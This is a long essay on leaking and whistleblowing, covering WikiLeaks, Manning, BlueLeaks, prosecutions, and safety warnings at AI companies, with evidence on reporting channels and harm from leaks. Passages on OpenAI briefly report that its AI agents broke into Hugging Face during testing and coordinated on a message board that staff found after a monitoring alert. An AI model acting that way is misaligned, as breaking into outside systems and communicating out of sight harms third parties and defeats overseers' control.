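Assange wanted leaks to do more than inform readers. Assange (2006), in *State and Terrorist Conspiracies*, described authoritarian rulers as conspirators who must plan in secret because people would resist their plans if they knew about them. He compared the conspirators to nails in a board and their communication to twine running between the nails. Some of the twine is thick because important information passes along it often, and some is thin. If the weight *w* of each link stands for the amount of important communication between two people, the "total conspiratorial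 power" of the group is the sum of all the weights:

*P* = Σ *w*

When *P* is zero, the conspirators are isolated individuals, but when it is high, they can take in information, think together and act on what they learn. Assassins traditionally weakened such a group by killing well-connected members, whereas Assange proposed weakening the links between members. In a second essay, he wrote that if one of the two main American parties gave up its phones, faxes and email, it would immediately lose to the other.

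He explained how leaks could have this effect in a note dated December 31, 2006. The more secretive or unjust an organization is, the more a leak frightens its leaders. They respond by restricting communication among themselves, and this "secrecy tax" makes the organization slower to understand events and adapt to them. An open and just organization has less to hide, so leaks harm it less. Where leaking is easy, unjust organizations should therefore lose power to more open ones.

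If this theory is right, a leak can weaken an organization even if few people read the documents, because the harm comes from the fear of another leak. The theory also gives supporters a reason to prefer publishing whole archives. Leaders who expect a newspaper to print a few extracts can keep writing to each other fairly freely, but they will be much more careful if anything they write could appear online.

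### Manning's files and the diplomatic cables

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks the archives that made it famous. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *WikiLeaks Founder Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced*, she downloaded four nearly complete government databases between January and May 2010. She also leaked a 2007 video of US Army helicopters firing on people and killing several. Manning later told her court-martial that she had hoped to start a public debate about the military and American foreign policy.

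| Material | What Manning took | What WikiLeaks published |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the war in Afghanistan | About 90,000 | About 75,000, on July 25, 2010 |
| Reports on the war in Iraq | About 400,000 | About 400,000, on October 22, 2010 |
| Assessments of Guantánamo Bay detainees | About 800 | About 800 |
| State Department cables | About 250,000 | Redacted selections from November 28, 2010; all 251,287, unredacted, on September 2, 2011 |

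WikiLeaks first shared the cables with the Guardian, The New York Times, Der Spiegel, Le Monde and El País, whose journalists kept the project secret for months, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Friend or Foe?* (2011). Only a few hundred redacted cables came out at first, and a wider group of media partners later took over the selection and redaction, according to Tambini's *Wikileaks* (2011). WikiLeaks still meant to build a complete "library" of the cables and expected to have published most of them by the end of November 2011.

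WikiLeaks lost control of the archive before then. *Leak at WikiLeaks* (Stöcker, 2011) reconstructed the events for Der Spiegel. Assange had put an encrypted file of all the cables on a server for David Leigh, a Guardian journalist. Assange wrote most of the password on a slip of paper and told Leigh the missing word. Afterwards he apparently left the file on the server in a hidden folder. Daniel Domscheit-Berg, WikiLeaks' German spokesman, took a copy of the server's data when he left the organization, apparently without knowing that it included the cables. When attackers tried to knock WikiLeaks offline, its supporters shared copies of its material, including the encrypted cables, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network from which nobody can recall a file.

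Leigh then printed the full password in a book about Assange published in early 2011. For months hardly anyone connected the password with the file. But Assange and Domscheit-Berg were feuding, and in August people close to Domscheit-Berg began talking about the hidden cables to show that Assange couldn't be trusted. A German weekly, Der Freitag, reported that the password was publicly available, without saying where, and readers went looking for it. By September 1, according to the Associated Press (2011), uncensored copies were circulating online. WikiLeaks put the whole archive on its site the next day.

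In an editorial, WikiLeaks (2011) accused Leigh of negligence and said that the Guardian had broken a confidentiality agreement. The Guardian replied that Assange had called the password temporary, and that WikiLeaks had had seven months to remove the file after the book came out. In the comments on Opinio Juris' *Former Media Partners Condemn Wikileaks* (2011), the law scholar Kevin Jon Heller found it odd that Leigh's detailed account of getting the password did not mention that it was temporary. Der Spiegel's conclusion, that several people had made mistakes, seems the fairest. Reading the file required the password, which Leigh had no need to print, and WikiLeaks had no good reason to leave the file on a server for months.

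None of this settles whether WikiLeaks should have posted the cables itself. WikiLeaks argued that intelligence contractors and governments would otherwise read them before the public did. It had also contacted the State Department on August 25 to ask whether officials had finished warning their informants. P. J. Crowley, a former State Department spokesman, agreed that any competent autocratic security service would have the file already or get it soon. But decrypting the file took some effort, and a local official or an angry neighbor was much less likely to try than a security service. *WikiLeaks reveals all, media groups criticize move* (2011) notes that after the posting, anyone anywhere could easily find the names of diplomatic sources.

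All five newspapers condemned the "needless publication of the complete data" and wrote that the decision was Assange's "and his alone". The number of people the release injured is disputed.

WikiLeaks' own editorial gives little support to publishing the archive unredacted. It credits the cables with hundreds of important news stories and with helping to start the Arab Spring. But the Arab Spring began while WikiLeaks and its partners were still releasing redacted cables in stages. In the week before the editorial, WikiLeaks sped up its releases and published more than 130,000 further cables, most of them unclassified. This is good evidence that the newspapers' first few hundred cables left out a lot that mattered, but it doesn't show that readers learned anything important from the names of informants.

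### The prosecutions of Manning and Assange

A court-martial convicted Manning in 2013 and sentenced her to 35 years in prison. President Barack Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May.

American prosecutors first indicted Assange in March 2018. He eventually faced 18 counts and up to 175 years in prison, according to JURIST's *Assange pleads guilty to one count of US espionage, walks free* (2024). Most of the counts concerned how he had obtained documents, including an alleged agreement to help Manning crack a password. Three concerned publication, but only of documents that named informants, so prosecutors did not charge him simply for publishing secrets in bulk.

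Assange fought extradition from Britain. His lawyers argued that he had done what investigative journalists do, and that exposing war crimes and torture outweighed the risk to a small number of sources. In January 2021 a London judge refused to extradite him because of his mental health, but rejected both arguments. In her ruling, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, she wrote that Assange had known nothing of the informants' circumstances and had no right to sacrifice their safety. She also doubted that the idea of "responsible journalism" could sensibly apply to "dumps" of data that almost any internet user can carry out. She accepted that the free-speech questions would have been different if he had merely received the documents from Manning.

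In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to one Espionage Act count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. The court sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison, and he went home to Australia. Because he pleaded guilty, no American jury decided whether publishing the names was a crime, so someone who posts a whole archive can't be sure of the protection that American newspapers usually enjoy. An AI company's employee would be more likely to face trade-secret claims than espionage charges, unless the company did classified work.

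### DDoSecrets and BlueLeaks

Best and a partner known only as "The Architect" launched DDoSecrets in December 2018, partly out of disappointment with WikiLeaks. Best had already published more than 11,000 of WikiLeaks' internal messages and accused it of deceiving people about its sources and data. According to The New Republic, DDoSecrets considers whether an archive is in the public interest and whether there is a prima facie case that it is genuine.

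Even when an archive passes, DDoSecrets sometimes gives it only to journalists and researchers because, as Best told The Record, it contains something sensitive or "the risk of abuse outweighs the benefits". Redaction is often not an option, since some archives contain ten million files, too many for anyone to review adequately. Limited release still gives supporters of mass publication much of what they want, because independent experts can read an archive in full and no single newsroom decides what it means. But somebody has to choose the experts. Durusau (2018) objected to this in *Distributed Denial of Secrets (#DDoSecrets)* on the day DDoSecrets launched, and called the group a new censor.

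BlueLeaks, which DDoSecrets published in June 2020, shows why the group is cautious. Hackers, not an insider, had taken 269 gigabytes of data from 251 American law enforcement websites, many of them run by "fusion centers", where police and federal agencies share intelligence. DDoSecrets spent a week removing especially sensitive material, such as information about victims and children. Hagerty's *‘BlueLeaks’ hack reveals years of law enforcement data* quotes Best admitting, "We probably missed things."

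Much of the rest had nothing to do with misconduct. The Intercept's *Hack of 251 Law Enforcement Websites Exposes Personal Data of 700,000 Cops* (2020) found private details for more than 711,000 accounts, often including home addresses and phone numbers. An internal police analysis obtained by KrebsOnSecurity (2020) listed bank account numbers and pictures of suspects among the leaked data. The archive also contained the source code behind the hacked websites. The Intercept's reporter, who advises DDoSecrets, discovered a security flaw in it while writing the story, and a malicious reader could have found it too. An AI company's incident records could be dangerous in the same way. OpenAI's were in early July 2026, when they described the unrepaired flaw in Artifactory.

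BlueLeaks revealed conduct that the public had reason to know about. During the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a student in Oregon asked a California law firm whether its lawyers would represent arrested protesters for free. A lawyer who read her message reported her anonymously as a terrorist. An investigator in a district attorney's office then filed a report on her with a fusion center under "Radicalization/Extremism". The archive held more than 1,200 reports of suspicious activity. A newsroom that received only a few of them could not have judged how often police recorded innocent behavior.

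Brendan McQuade, who had written a book on fusion centers, used the BlueLeaks files for articles that exposed police malfeasance in Maine and drew attention to a whistleblower's lawsuit against the state's fusion center. Maine's House of Representatives voted to close the center, but the bill never passed the Senate. The Maine case suggests that Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, was too pessimistic when he had earlier told KrebsOnSecurity that he would be surprised if the files produced much evidence of misconduct.

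McQuade said the hacked files gave "a very different picture" from the documents that public records officers choose to release. That is a strong argument against letting the police select the evidence, but a weaker one against letting journalists do it, because a newsroom with the whole archive could have found the same files. As a researcher, McQuade could also have asked DDoSecrets for access if it had kept the archive closed to the public.

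Some archives reach people no editor would have thought to send them to. In early 2021 DDoSecrets published 32 terabytes of posts and videos that a hacktivist had collected from the social network Parler, including footage of the attack on the US Capitol. Congressional investigators played some of the videos at Donald Trump's second impeachment trial.

### Does fear of leaks stop wrongdoing?

Assange may well be right that leaks make organizations more secretive, but it is less clear that secrecy stops them from doing harm. Mother Jones (2010) objected that closed networks become less effective overall, but not necessarily at the things people want them to stop doing. Stalin's government remained very good at purges throughout the Second World War, and it still won the war, though it lost more of its own soldiers in doing so.

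Poor communication can also hide a danger from the people who are supposed to prevent it. American agencies might have uncovered the plot behind the attacks of September 11, 2001, if they had shared their separate databases. Congress had fusion centers set up to solve this problem, but sharing more information was not enough by itself. A Senate investigation found in 2012 that the centers had produced no useful intelligence against terrorism.

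Assange would reply that a just organization has little to fear from leaks and so has no need to restrict communication. But honest organizations have secrets too. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, argued against Assange that discretion is valuable in good government. However responsibly an AI company behaves, it has to keep its model weights and any known, unrepaired flaws secret. If employees might publish everything, a careful company has as much reason as a reckless one to limit who can read its incident records.

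Manning's files and BlueLeaks came from an army, diplomats and police forces, so any prediction about an AI company's safety records is partly guesswork. The OpenAI incidents at least show how restricting communication could harm such a company. Several groups of staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, but their leaders didn't realize why the message board mattered. If more employees had compared these signs, someone might have recognized the danger in time.

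If OpenAI had feared that its whole archive would be published, it might have shown each warning to fewer people. That would have slowed the company down, as Assange's theory predicts, but OpenAI could have kept running the tests. Fewer employees could have objected or told Reuters about the wiki.

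## Do the legal channels work?

People who argue about whether a reporting channel works often mean different things by "works": that the company or a regulator receives the warning and understands it, that somebody deals with the danger, or that the person who gave the warning is not harmed. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company can thank an employee and change nothing, or fix the problem and dismiss the person who found it. Most of the evidence measures only one of the three results.

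### Warnings that reached OpenAI's leaders

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives because they feared that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new safeguards.

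The reporters saw the emails, so the story of the warning doesn't depend on what people remembered after the breach, but the claim that nothing changed rests on the employees' word. It is also uncertain whether closer monitoring would have prevented the break-in. According to OpenAI's own timeline, staff advised that a test could continue even after a monitoring alert had led them to the agents' message board.

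*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising hazards. The two employees did reach the people in charge, but those people put the release date first.

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily. For example, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI told Reuters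 that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. This was weeks after the Hugging Face breach, which may have persuaded management to act after employees had failed to persuade them.

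The Reuters account also gives some reason to doubt that SB 53's internal channel will work just because directors see the reports. OpenAI's directors had already heard these complaints, and some of the staff who made them came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, described a similar experience. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Turner tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending the lab's chief, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. Turner said that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. If so, his proposals got further than most, but nothing obliged the company to wait for the review.

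### The January 2026 dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president and safety executive, in January 2026. She had opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had raised concerns about child safety. Landymore, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report for Futurism, writes that the firing followed a leave of absence. OpenAI said it fired her because she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, an explanation she called "absolutely false".

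The dispute is over whether Beiermeister lost her job because of her objections, not whether she raised them. It would support the company's account if it had begun looking into the discrimination complaint before she objected to the product, and hers if the complaint surfaced only afterward. Outsiders rarely see records that would show the order of events unless a lawsuit makes them public.

Even if the record supported her account of why OpenAI fired her, she could still lose under California law. Section 1102.5 would protect her objections only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the product broke a law, and sexual content in a chatbot is far from meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

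Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is a warning to everyone still at the company. This is plausible even if OpenAI's explanation is true, because her former colleagues can't check it. They know only that an executive objected to a launch and was gone within weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three that autumn for a "breach of trust". Those firings may well have made her former colleagues even more cautious.

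### Jacob Coxon's warning without documents

An employee can also bypass the reporting channels and speak publicly without handing over any documents. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the post had more than 115 million views within days. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

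Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said AI development needed to slow down. Coxon testified voluntarily before the New York City Council on October 5. Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, testified under subpoena.

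No internal report at an AI company is known to have drawn a response like this, but it is harder to say how much of the response Coxon caused. The wiki incident had become public only days before he resigned, and OpenAI's other break-ins were already in the news. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), which summarizes an Axios investigation, links Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown to Hubinger's statement rather than Coxon's. It also reports that both companies went on developing more powerful systems.

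Coxon's warning also differed in kind from that of the two OpenAI employees who sent the emails. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. Some of his testimony was more concrete, such as his statement that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully, but he gave the public no record to check this testimony against.

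Companies can easily answer general warnings with general assurances. At the hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, replied, "I don't know", and said that a chance of 1, 10 or 20 percent would be equally unacceptable. A question about why staff had let a particular test continue would have been harder to deflect, but the council could have asked it only if someone had told it about the test.

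Speaking in this way does have a practical advantage, because opinions and broad descriptions reveal few trade secrets. But whether it is safe depends on the speaker's contract. Someone bound by the lifelong non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI used until 2024 could not safely have said what Coxon said. Menin encouraged current and former staff to come forward with information "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*), but an invitation from the council doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement.

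### Six people who gave their names

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has tried to look for patterns across cases. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases from AI and large technology companies and published 22 of them, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous ones. All six named people tried internal channels first and then went outside, and in every case the company changed something. Two of the six are Kokotajlo and Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal documents. The other four are less well known as whistleblowers on AI:

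| Person and company | Concern | What changed | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project | Resigned after about a month of seeking answers internally |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle and workplace safety | His reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles | Faced surveillance and sanctions; won two legal cases and about £10,000; still unemployed |
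| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that produced violent and sexual pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on sale | Still employed by Microsoft |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Suppression of research on AI risks | Google set up a responsible AI unit | Forced out |

These results look better for safety than for the people who raised the problems. Only one of the six still worked for the company where they had raised the problem, and Krupski could not find a job even though the courts had sided with him. But the sample can't show how often companies respond to warnings. AIWI chose cases that were already public, and a case is more likely to become public and be remembered if something came of it. The list would not include an employee who gave up after a manager ignored their warning, or one whose manager quickly fixed the problem.

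AIWI's evidence on cause is also uneven. It says in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced SB 53 and in another that the direct link is unknown. It relied on public sources and contacted the individuals, but did not ask the companies for their side.

The 16 anonymous cases came to light between March 2025 and February 2026, all through journalists. Six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. In one case, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. AIWI writes that in every case the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. Because AIWI selected people who had gone to reporters, few of them were likely to have been satisfied with the alternatives.

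Anonymity gave these people only limited protection. One of the 16 cases is about OpenAI's search for leakers. The company's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, documents and email, and used it to compare news stories with records of who had seen the information.

There is little evidence about staff who have never gone public. The AIWI survey in which every respondent doubted that the government would understand their concerns did not settle how well internal channels work. In separate interviews with AIWI, many current and former employees said they did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using it. Such interviews can reveal why people stay silent, but they aren't a reliable way to estimate what share of staff feel the same way, since people with a grievance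 are more likely to talk to an organization that supports whistleblowers.

### The SEC's award program

Finance has much better records. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties.

In fiscal 2021, about 60 percent of award recipients in the SEC whistleblower program were current or former insiders, according to Constantine Cannon's *SEC Whistleblower Program Reports Stunning 2021 Results*. Three-quarters of those insiders, or about 45 percent of all recipients, were counted as having first raised their concerns inside the company. Supporters of internal reporting often cite the figure as three-quarters of all recipients. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the count also included insiders who had not reported internally but knew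 that the company was already aware of the violation.

The share had been higher before. According to Freshfields, another law firm, 83 percent of the insiders who had received awards by the end of fiscal 2017 had told the company first. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) took the decline as a sign that internal reporting was becoming less common. But companies differ so much that the mix of cases in a single year could also explain it.

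Either way, the figure shows how successful whistleblowers began, but it is very little evidence of how well companies respond to internal reports. Someone whose company corrects its accounts after an internal report seldom has a reason to go to the SEC. Companies could resolve nine out of ten complaints, and nearly all award recipients could still be people who had complained internally without success.

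The total amount the SEC awards to whistleblowers varies greatly from year to year. In fiscal 2021 it awarded more than $563 million to 108 people. In fiscal 2024 it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, two of whom shared $98 million, according to Arnold & Porter (2024). The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists awards of just over $60 million to 48 people. The agency denied awards to 275 people that year. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, calculates that the SEC granted about 16 percent of the claims it decided, down from about 35 percent a year earlier.

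Some claimants who were denied had never sent their information to the SEC, and others had sent information that its staff did not use, so a denial does not necessarily mean that the agency ignored a good tip. The number of tips is also a poor measure of how well the channel works, because two people sent roughly 12,000 of the about 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025.

The program does show that a government agency can act on insiders' information. In fiscal 2021, about 56 percent of awards went to people whose tips had led to a new investigation. In one of the 2025 cases, a whistleblower received about $2 million for alerting the SEC to a possible ongoing fraud, which the agency then helped to stop. In another, several people shared about $12 million, but the SEC noted that some of them had suffered hardships because of their reports.

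A financial award can compensate a whistleblower for a lost career, but few AI laws try to do this. One bill before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company pays for breaking the law. This would encourage employees to report false safety statements or missed deadlines. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would receive no award, because there would be no fine to share.

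An SEC award would also come late, because the agency pays only after a case has ended and it has decided the claim. In its report for 2025, the SEC does not say how long claimants waited. It reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblowers had unreasonably delayed reporting.

### Studies of fraud and retaliation

Another popular statistic is that about 40 percent of frauds come to light through tips. It comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2018 *Report to the Nations* put the figure at 40 percent. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, tips exposed 43 percent of the 1,921 cases, far more than internal audits or any other method. Employees supplied just over half of those tips, so they exposed roughly 22 percent of the frauds. The other tips came from customers, suppliers and others.

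This is good evidence that companies should listen to their staff, but the sample includes only frauds that somebody discovered and an examiner investigated, so it can't show what fraction of all fraud is reported by employees. The data also cover only detection and don't show whether the person who gave the tip kept their job.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, more than either the SEC or the companies' auditors. Among employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent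 in other industries. The size of the gap suggests that rewards matter, although health care differs from other industries in many other ways.

The 82 percent figure covers people who became known for exposing major frauds, so it shouldn't be applied to everyone who raises a problem with a manager. Surveys of ordinary workers cover more typical cases but give unstable results. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that 79 percent of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. Both figures depend on employees' own judgment of why their treatment got worse, and they differ too much for either to be treated as a settled rate.

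These studies suggest that retaliation is common, at least according to whistleblowers. None of them gives the rate at AI companies. Skilled AI researchers may find new jobs more easily than most workers, but they may also have far more unvested equity to lose.

### Theranos and Thomas Drake

Two cases show how much depends on the official who receives a report. Theranos, a private California company, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw that its machines gave unreliable results. In 2014 Shultz took his concerns to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sent a scornful reply. Shultz and Cheung both resigned. Shultz also complained anonymously to New York's health department, but the company carried on.

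Shultz and Cheung later spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. In September 2015 Cheung also wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, and inspectors visited Theranos that month. Carreyrou's first story appeared in October. In July 2016 the agency revoked the certificate of the company's California laboratory and barred Holmes for two years from running a laboratory. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

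The press and the regulator each did something the other couldn't. Carreyrou's articles made patients, investors and business partners question Theranos's claims, while the inspectors could enter the laboratory, examine its records and stop it from testing patients. Neither protected the two employees from the company's lawyers, who threatened them with legal action, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs.

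Thomas Drake, a senior executive at the National Security Agency, had much less success. After the September 11 attacks, he came to believe that the agency was wasting money on a surveillance project called Trailblazer and spying on Americans illegally. He told his superiors, the agency's inspector general and congressional investigators. He was also an important source for a complaint that several former officials sent to the Defense Department's inspector general in 2002. The resulting audit supported much of their criticism of Trailblazer, but it was secret, and the agency did not abandon the project until 2006.

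By then Drake had begun sending information to a reporter at The Baltimore Sun. He said that none of it was classified. The FBI searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including five Espionage Act counts of keeping national defense information without permission. He faced up to 35 years in prison. Shortly before trial in 2011, prosecutors dropped the ten felony charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding the authorized use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to a year of probation plus community service.

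The audit suggests that official channels were of some use to Drake, although his experience is often taken as proof that they are useless. Investigators listened and largely agreed about Trailblazer. But an inspector general can only investigate and recommend, whereas the laboratory regulator could compare Theranos with published standards and shut its laboratory. AI staff without security clearances would be more likely to face a lawsuit, like Shultz and Cheung, than prosecution under the Espionage Act. But if the danger they report is lawful, California's attorney general may be unable to stop it, just as the inspector general could not cancel Trailblazer.

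### Internal reports that succeed

All of these cases became public because something had gone wrong. If an AI researcher notices that a test environment is connected to the internet, tells a colleague and sees it disconnected within the hour, no journalist will write about it. There could be hundreds of such reports at OpenAI for every one that executives set aside, but there could also be many ignored warnings that never became public because no accident followed. We can't tell from the published cases which is more common.

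*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) partly avoids this problem by using records from a company that runs internal reporting systems for about a thousand American public companies. These records include reports that never reached the press. Companies whose staff used the systems more later faced fewer serious lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Managers may have heard about problems in time to fix them, or well-run companies may both attract more reports and get into less trouble.

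Nobody has published a similar study of AI companies, and the new laws will not provide the data for one. SB 53's quarterly reports go to a company's officers and directors, and the attorney general's yearly summary will cover only reports that reached the state. A company could provide the data without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many safety concerns its staff raised, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later.

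## How much harm do leaks do, and does redaction prevent it?

An employee whose warnings have no effect may consider leaking, and whether that is justified depends partly on how much damage the leak would do. Nobody has measured this for AI companies. The best evidence comes from the US government, which spent years investigating the effects of Chelsea Manning's and Edward Snowden's disclosures. Officials made many claims about the damage. Some predicted harm, others alleged it without proof, and a few described what happened to a particular person. The type of harm also matters, including whether a leak hurt people, disrupted operations or made others less willing to speak frankly.

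### The search for deaths after Manning's leaks

Soon after WikiLeaks published the Afghan war reports in July 2010, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Julian Assange might have on his hands "the blood of some young soldier or that of an Afghan family". The fear was reasonable, because a Taliban spokesman had said that the group was studying the reports to find informers and knew how to punish them. *DoD Sees No Intelligence Compromise from Wikileaks Docs* (Aftergood, 2010) describes a letter that Defense Secretary Robert Gates sent to the Senate that August. Gates wrote that the review had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods exposed, but that the reports named Afghans who had cooperated with American forces, which was likely to cause significant harm.

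Gates put Brigadier General Robert Carr in charge of a task force to assess the damage. In July 2013 Carr testified first for the prosecution at the sentencing hearing of Manning, then known as Bradley. He initially told the judge that publishing the Afghan reports had led to one death, according to Nextgov's *The Government Can't Connect a Single Death to Bradley Manning's Leaks* (2013). But the only evidence was a Taliban claim to have executed an informer, and the man's name was not in the reports. Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths* explains that the judge refused to admit the claim because it was hearsay. Carr also knew of no one in Iraq who had died because the war reports named them, according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names*.

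This testimony is strong evidence because Carr's job had been to look for such cases and the prosecutors wanted a long sentence. It shows that the government could not prove a single death three years after publication. Some people may still have died because of the leak, since Carr said that officials had been unable to find some of those named. Others named had died before the leak, and some turned out to have been insurgents.

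The government had no better evidence of harm in 2024. When Assange pleaded guilty, the judge noted that the government had identified no "personal victim" and concluded that the publication had caused no known physical injury. Reuters' *US calls Julian Assange actions dangerous even as judge notes no victims* (2024) reports that journalists repeatedly asked the State Department for examples of harm. Its spokesperson gave none, but said the department had done an "extraordinary amount of work" to get people out of harm's way. If so, the leak may have been more dangerous than the lack of known injuries suggests.

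American prosecutors had alleged more harm during Assange's extradition case. Baraitser, in *The Government of the United States of America v Julian Paul Assange*, summarizes their claims that the publications had put hundreds of people at risk. They said that some of these people had moved, some had been arrested or investigated in their own countries, and some had "disappeared", although the United States could not prove that WikiLeaks was the cause. Correspondence seized in the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound showed that he had obtained the Afghan reports and the diplomatic cables, but not that he used them against anyone they named.

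### What the military's own reviews predicted

Carr's task force finished an assessment in June 2011, after more than 20 agencies had reviewed over 740,000 pages line by line. BuzzFeed News obtained a copy through a lawsuit in 2017. The task force concluded that the leaked Afghan documents would not have a "significant impact" on American operations, but that they could do "serious damage" to informants and the Afghan population. BuzzFeed News summarized this as a finding that the leaks had caused no real harm to US interests, which goes further than the passages it quoted. More than half of the assessment is still blacked out.

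An earlier military review shows how officials could arrive at alarming numbers. In January 2011 the Joint IED Defeat Organization, which worked to counter roadside bombs, examined 111,000 leaked records about such bombs in Iraq. Analysts read 1,890 of them and used software to assess the rest. They classed about 40 percent of the records as compromises and predicted more intimidation and assassination of local people. But a quarter of these compromises, or 10 percent of all the records, revealed only procedures that insurgents could easily observe and could not easily counter. The high-severity group, which exposed methods of collecting intelligence, for example, made up 13 percent. These figures measure what the records contained, and nobody has published a count of attacks that resulted from the leak.

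Carr also testified about harm to operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manning's disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013). He said sources had stopped talking, details of supply lines had become public, and negotiations to move detainees out of Guantánamo Bay had stalled. These are plausible effects of releasing so many military records, but the prosecution presented much of its evidence of damage in closed session, so the public can't judge how serious the effects were.

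### People who had to flee or lost their posts

The clearest case of harm to a person is Argaw Ashine, an Ethiopian journalist. In August 2011, as WikiLeaks sped up its release of the cables, it published one that named Ashine and mentioned an unnamed source in the Ethiopian government who had told him about plans to arrest newspaper editors. Police questioned him and gave him 24 hours to identify the source, and he fled the country. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ Impact* (2011) called this the first case the committee had confirmed of a cable having direct repercussions for a journalist.

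WikiLeaks replied that the cable did not describe Ashine as an American informant and mentioned him only in passing. The committee's answer, *In Ethiopia case, a response to WikiLeaks* (2011), said that this made no difference to his interrogators, who wanted to know his source. To protect Ashine, someone redacting the cable would have had to realize that a passing mention could be dangerous.

Other people lost their positions. Dishneau (2013) reports in *State Dept. 'horrified' by WikiLeaks releases* that Washington recalled Gene Cretz, its ambassador to Libya, after the cables revealed his candid reports on Muammar Gaddafi. Carlos Pascual, the ambassador to Mexico, left after his criticism of the Mexican security forces in a cable angered the country's president. Germany's foreign minister dismissed a top aide who had told American diplomats about coalition talks.

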